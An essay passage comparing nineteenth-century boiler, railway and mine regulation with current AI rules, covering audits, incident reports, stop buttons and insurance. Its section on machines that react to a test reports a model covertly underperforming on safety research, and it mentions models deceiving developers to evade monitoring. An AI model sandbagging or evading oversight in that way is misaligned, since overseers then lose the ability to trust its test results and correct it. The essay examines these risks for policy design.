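Hadfield and Clark also credit the Franklin Institute, a private society, with the standards that dealt with the danger. But the federal government paid for the institute's boiler experiments, and Congress took until 1852 to turn much of what was learned from them into effective law. This does not weaken the main argument that if boilers raised political questions engineers could not settle, AI will surely raise more.

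Hadfield and Clark propose a market in regulation. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers and, Hadfield and Clark hope, invent better ways to check AI systems.

The closest precedent among the historical cases is British boiler insurance, in which competing companies inspected the boilers, apparently with some success. Their weakness was that customers who disliked a strict inspection could switch insurers or go uninsured.

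Companies required to hire a regulator could still shop for a lenient one. The 1838 Act required steamboat owners to have inspections, but inspectors who depended on the owners' fees had good reason to go easy on them. So the scheme depends heavily on how well the government can audit the regulators.

Auditing is much easier when accidents are common enough to count. At the British rates of the 1860s, 10,000 boilers would have had about 18 explosions in three years, compared with about 6 for 10,000 insured boilers. That difference is enough to tell a good inspector from a poor one. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a catastrophe might happen once or never, so a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for years. Regulatory markets seem better suited to frequent harms, such as a bank's AI approving fraudulent payments.

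### Regulating effects

In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that governments should regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. He gives the example of railways, where he says regulation covered only effects such as rates and worker safety: "We didn't regulate the railroad tracks and switches".

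Wheeler is wrong about the railways. The British Act of 1889 let the Board of Trade order companies to interlock their signals with their points (switches). In the United States, Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes in 1893, and regulators ordered train control in 1922. The coupler law is especially hard to reconcile with Wheeler's claim because it protected workers by changing the equipment.

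He could have made a better case from performance standards, such as the 1889 rule on self-applying brakes or the 1852 rule on water in steamboat boilers. But those rules required results that an inspector could check before anyone was hurt. Laws that applied only after harm had occurred did less. For example, Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for an inquiry after each explosion, but the number of explosions hardly fell in the first few years.

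Wheeler also argues that older technologies spread slowly enough for society to catch up, and says that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. Within a country, machines could spread much faster, in far less time than Parliament took to act on boilers. Watt's governor spread throughout England within about ten years of the first copy, and self-acting mules were in more than 60 mills less than five years after Roberts patented his improved version.

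Wheeler argued for patience partly on the grounds that research towards human-like AI was not moving at an alarming pace, which is much less convincing now. Waiting to see a technology's effects is reasonable when the first accidents are small and the technology changes slowly, but much riskier when either condition is in doubt.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had named cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, that a machine might act so quickly and irrevocably that people could not intervene before it had finished. He argued that people should therefore make sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Being able to understand the machine in principle would not help if understanding it took longer than the machine took to act, just as a driver who knows how a car works may still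 hit a wall before he can brake.

The contact mine is an early example. Navies built it to sink enemy warships, but it exploded against any ship that touched it. Nobody could intervene between the touch and the explosion, so any safeguard, such as those in the 1907 Convention, had to be in place beforehand.

Mill engines posed a milder form of the same problem, since a runaway engine could burst its flywheel before an attendant reached the steam valve. American insurers asked for a separate automatic stop.

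This remedy works when the danger shows up as a simple quantity, such as speed or pressure. Wiener worried about machines that learn and discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer. It is easy to design a stop that trips at a set speed, but much harder to say in advance what a learning machine must not do. The old devices are useful examples of how to act in time, but they help very little with choosing the right purpose.

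### How far an analogy can go

Most historical comparisons with AI involve more recent technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with four of them.

| | Security or safety risks | Both civilian and military uses | Hard to enter the field | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
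| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on how risky AI turns out to be and how hard it is to build. If AI threatens widespread harm and needs expensive hardware that governments can track, nuclear controls might be a useful model. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he points to genetic engineering, where scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safeguards. If it poses little risk, private bodies could govern it, as they do the Internet.

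A factory boiler would get the same four answers as genetic engineering, which suggests that such a table leaves out a lot. Vermeer says he chose his cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them, and partly because they differed from one another. That is a sensible way to check popular ideas, but it does not produce a representative sample of past technologies.

He quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half", and his examples include failures. American export controls on encryption did not keep it from determined users, and they encouraged companies to build in deliberately weak versions. Researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice in 2023.

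Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, in response to critics who often object that software is nothing like uranium. It can supply concepts, warn against mistakes or make bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction inspired "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

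These are legitimate uses, but none of them shows that a policy would work. A failed plan from the 1940s can make an ambitious treaty easier to imagine without making it more likely to succeed. Hatz reports similar cautions from other scholars, who point out that nobody can rerun history with a different policy, that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that the surviving records may be biased. Her review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it cannot show how often researchers looked at nuclear history and found nothing useful.

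Two writers studied early electricity regulation for about two weeks in 2022. They acknowledged that neither had a background in history, and one thought their work more likely than not to contain an important error. But they found a helpful parallel in fire insurance. In 1881 New York's fire insurers published rules for electrical wiring, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. As with boilers, the people who would have to pay for an accident had a reason to set standards.

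That parallel with boilers is informative because it identifies a mechanism that appears in more than one industry. To apply it to AI, someone would have to show that insurers could bear the cost of an AI accident and tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

An analogy also needs a known outcome. The figures for insured boilers are imperfect, but they compare boilers with and without insurance. The usual story of the Red Flag Act has no such comparison. Failures matter as well as successes, so anyone who cites the self-applying brake as proof that mandatory safety devices work should also consider the Evans safety guard, which apparently did not work well. There are so many old laws that a writer can find one to support almost any view of AI, and an example chosen that way makes the view more memorable without making it more likely to be true.

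### The neglect of control devices

Very little of this literature is about automatic control. Lindsey mentions safety valves and fusible plugs only in passing, and Wheeler discusses railways but not their brakes or signals. None of Vermeer's four technologies is a control device. The main exception is the debate on autonomous weapons, where historians and campaigners have looked closely at naval mines.

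The closest work outside AI policy is Nancy Leveson's *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994). Leveson, a computer scientist, compared the early history of these engines with the use of computers to control dangerous equipment. She thought that computers had so far caused few accidents because engineers had been cautious about putting them in charge of such equipment, and that this caution was fading. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* carried the article in 2021. It discusses software in general, not machines that learn.

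Writers on AI policy have unfortunately neglected control devices, which provide good evidence on when a person should be able to overrule an automatic system, a question AI developers also face. American railway regulators argued about this in the 1920s, largely without data. A later British trial of speed limiters recorded how the same drivers behaved with and without the device. No such comparison exists for the Red Flag Act.

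## Current AI rules compared with the precedents

Lawmakers have begun to apply most of the old legal tools to AI, usually without mentioning the earlier rules for boilers or brakes. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the European Union has a broader AI Act.

The three state laws are very similar. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's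 control. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
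| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Congress could still override all three state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The Senate draft's power to block a model would resemble the certificate that American passenger steamboats needed, whereas none of the state laws requires permission to release a model.

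### Incident reports

The closest precedent for the reporting rules is Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which gave owners 24 hours to report an explosion. The Act provided for more follow-up than the current AI rules do. The Board of Trade could send an engineer to investigate and had to publish the results, so other owners could learn what had failed.

California exempts its reports from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). From 2027 the state's emergency office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary. New York exempts its reports too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense because a report on how someone broke into a model could help the next attacker, a risk that reports on corroded boilers did not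 pose. But a confidential report does not warn other developers. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could at least exchange reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has been hurt therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report it. New York uses the same criteria, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

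One part of the definition does cover events before any harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The 1871 steamboat law required a register with a similar purpose, which recorded excess pressure even when no boiler burst.

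New York is still setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. Its new AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### Yearly audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.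 Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The closest precedent for AI audits is the American steamboat law of 1838, under which owners paid inspectors for each visit. Illinois has removed part of that conflict of interest by barring developers from paying more for a favourable report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing the next year's work. Congress addressed the steamboat inspectors' conflict of interest in 1852 by sending the fees to the Treasury and paying inspectors salaries. New York funds its AI office similarly, by dividing the cost among large developers.

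Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The judges who appointed steamboat inspectors had similar trouble finding people who were both expert and independent.

The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The Act requires the developer to follow a framework that the developer writes itself, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor could therefore pass a developer that followed a weak framework. The yearly visits by French mining engineers had a similar limitation, since the engineers mostly checked that a boiler had the required devices.

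### Stop functions and human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output, and stop them with a button or something similar. The nearest precedent is the American insurers' rulebook of 1914, which required steam engines to have a separate stop that people could trigger from points around the plant. The stop also worked automatically when the engine reached a speed limit, and owners had to test it periodically.

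These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. British railway companies also received extensions for fitting automatic brakes, but only after the Board of Trade had issued its orders.

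The Act requires that a system, when stopped, be left in a safe state, which is easy for software that sorts job applications. It is harder for an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records, since an abrupt halt could leave them unusable. The labourer at Greenwich made a similar unsafe stop when he shut off an engine that was running too fast but left the fire lit and the safety valve fastened.

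A rule that only guarantees people the option of overruling a system also does not ensure that they will do so at the right time. Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In the British trial of speed limiters, drivers did the opposite and overrode the device most where they needed it.

Whether Article 14 applies depends on how people use a system, not how powerful it is. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models, which generally become stricter at 10^25 operations, but none of them require a stop button. In the United States, SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down, but SB 53 dropped this requirement, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Spangler reports that New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch".

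### Performance standards

The major AI laws do not specify how often a system may fail. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator should set a maximum failure rate, and the conditions in which it applies, before anyone tests the system. The closest precedent is the royal commission's 1877 proposal that every British train should be able to stop within 500 yards, whatever brakes it used.

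Their example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The tester starts with images that the system classifies correctly and makes many copies of each with small random changes, such as added glare or scratches on the lens. For every altered image, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be converted to one, its tail gives an estimate of how often the system would misclassify the altered images. The tester averages these estimates over all the original images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the regulator's limit. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works internally, so the test can be used on products whose makers keep the details secret.

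The method's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values on networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which were small enough for researchers to calculate the exact answer. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

The limit in the braking example is far more demanding. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours and calculate the margin with a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 99 per cent sure that the true failure rate is no more than t above the estimate, the tester needs

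n = ln(100) / 2t²

images. If t is one in a thousand, that is about 2.3 million images. If t is one in a billion, it is about 2.3 × 10^18, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. Simply counting failures would be cheaper, but the system would still have to get through about 4.6 billion random trials without a single one. So the method as described could support modest limits but not the one in its own example.

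A certificate would also leave out some failures. The test starts from images that the system gets right, so it does not count pedestrians the system misses in clear conditions. With language models, the scores often do not follow a bell curve when the tester adds typing errors, and the formal guarantee then does not hold. Ordinary benchmarks are not a safe alternative either. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes to a request's format made leading models switch between refusing and helping with harmful tasks 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

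Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend a more flexible approach. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and someone independent reviews it. In one of their sketches, the limit is a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Safety cases became common in industries like energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics said that fixed design rules did not make companies examine the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Critics, including Leveson, say safety cases can give false assurance.

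### Insurance

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The clauses were issued for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

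Other firms sell cover for specific losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering companies a policy that covers losses when their AI tools perform worse than expected, for example if a customer sues over a chatbot's error. Armilla assesses the model before covering it, as does Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

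These insurers therefore inspect what they insure, as the British boiler insurers did. But the boiler insurers inspected the machine that could blow up a factory. A policy on a customer-service chatbot gives an insurer reason to check how often the chatbot is wrong, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. None of the three state laws requires developers to insure against catastrophes.

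### Company limits

Developers also set limits for themselves. Their safety frameworks typically name dangerous capabilities that would call for extra precautions. By 2024, before any of the state laws, 16 companies had committed to publishing such a framework and four had published one, according to Buhl and colleagues. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model.

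The closest precedent for voluntary limits on AI is the British railway companies that fitted automatic brakes before 1889, when the Board of Trade could only advise them to. The company that ran the Armagh trains had not fitted these brakes. A voluntary limit on AI similarly does not restrain a competitor that declines to adopt one.

The state laws can make some voluntary promises binding, because a large developer has to follow its published framework. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

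### Machines that react to a test

Unlike a boiler, an AI model might behave differently when inspected. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

A model that holds back without disclosing it undermines any test that assumes it will behave the same way afterwards, though the finding does not show that a model behaves differently whenever an auditor is watching. Levy and Perl's method treats failures as random, so a model that recognised the test could pass it and then fail in use.

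Inspectors have dealt with deception before, but by people rather than machines. The locked pressure register on steamboats was meant to reveal tampering between inspections, and monitoring an AI model during ordinary use applies the same idea. An auditor could also give a model the same task with different stated purposes and compare the results. These remedies are only partial. The register had to record only pressure, but nobody has found a single quantity that shows whether a model is holding back.

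### Too few accidents to price

British boiler insurers could learn from many similar failures, but insurers of frontier AI have no such record of catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covered five developers for 20 years without a catastrophe. At 95 per cent confidence, those 100 company-years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 3 per cent per developer. For a loss of $1 billion, a 3 per cent risk would justify a premium of $30 million a year, while a risk of one in 10,000 would justify $100,000. The insurer could not tell which was closer to the truth. Boilers also usually burst one at a time, whereas AI losses could arrive together because thousands of businesses may rely on the same faulty model.

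The boiler insurers also started without good statistics, but they managed by keeping many payouts small and spending most of the premium on inspection. AI insurers could do the same for common failures and gradually learn which precautions work. It is much less certain that those precautions would also prevent a catastrophe, so governments would probably have to rely on something other than the price of insurance for the largest risks.

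### The speed of change

Fourteen years separated the first two Steamboat Acts, but an AI audit method designed in 2026 could easily be out of date by 2028. Illinois's governor signed the audit law in July 2026, about 18 months before audits begin. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. If the trend continued, it would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. However, METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily proportionally more dangerous.

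AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also contain ways to adapt. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and New York's regulator can write new rules. The board of steamboat inspectors had a similar power, but the Red Flag Act had no such provision. Legislatures have also moved faster, and all three governors signed their laws within about ten months.

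Another objection is that nobody understands AI models well enough to regulate them. Boiler law also began before engineers understood why boilers exploded. France required safety valves and fusible plates eight years before the Franklin Institute began its experiments. In the United States, the 1838 Act had no measurable effect, and the more successful Act of 1852 drew on the institute's research. This history supports regulating early if the first law helps produce the knowledge needed for the next one. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for future regulation, but the law's incident reports are confidential, which makes it harder for anyone outside government to build that evidence.

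### Copies

An inspector who condemned a boiler knew where it was, but model weights are a computer file, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or stop button. Some developers publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and cannot recall them afterwards. The 1907 Convention dealt with a comparable loss of control by requiring anchored mines to become harmless when they broke loose, but developers have no proven way to make a stolen model harmless.

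Copying has advantages for regulators as well. Every boiler needed its own pressure test because each had its own plates and rivets, but identical copies of a model need only one thorough examination, at least when they run with the same tools and safeguards. A developer that hosts its own model can also correct every copy it runs with a single update, whereas boiler owners had to replace worn safety valves one by one. Running a large model still takes powerful chips, which governments can trace more easily than files.

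Those advantages depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It would be sensible to make them report a theft as soon as they discover it, rather than only after someone has been hurt.
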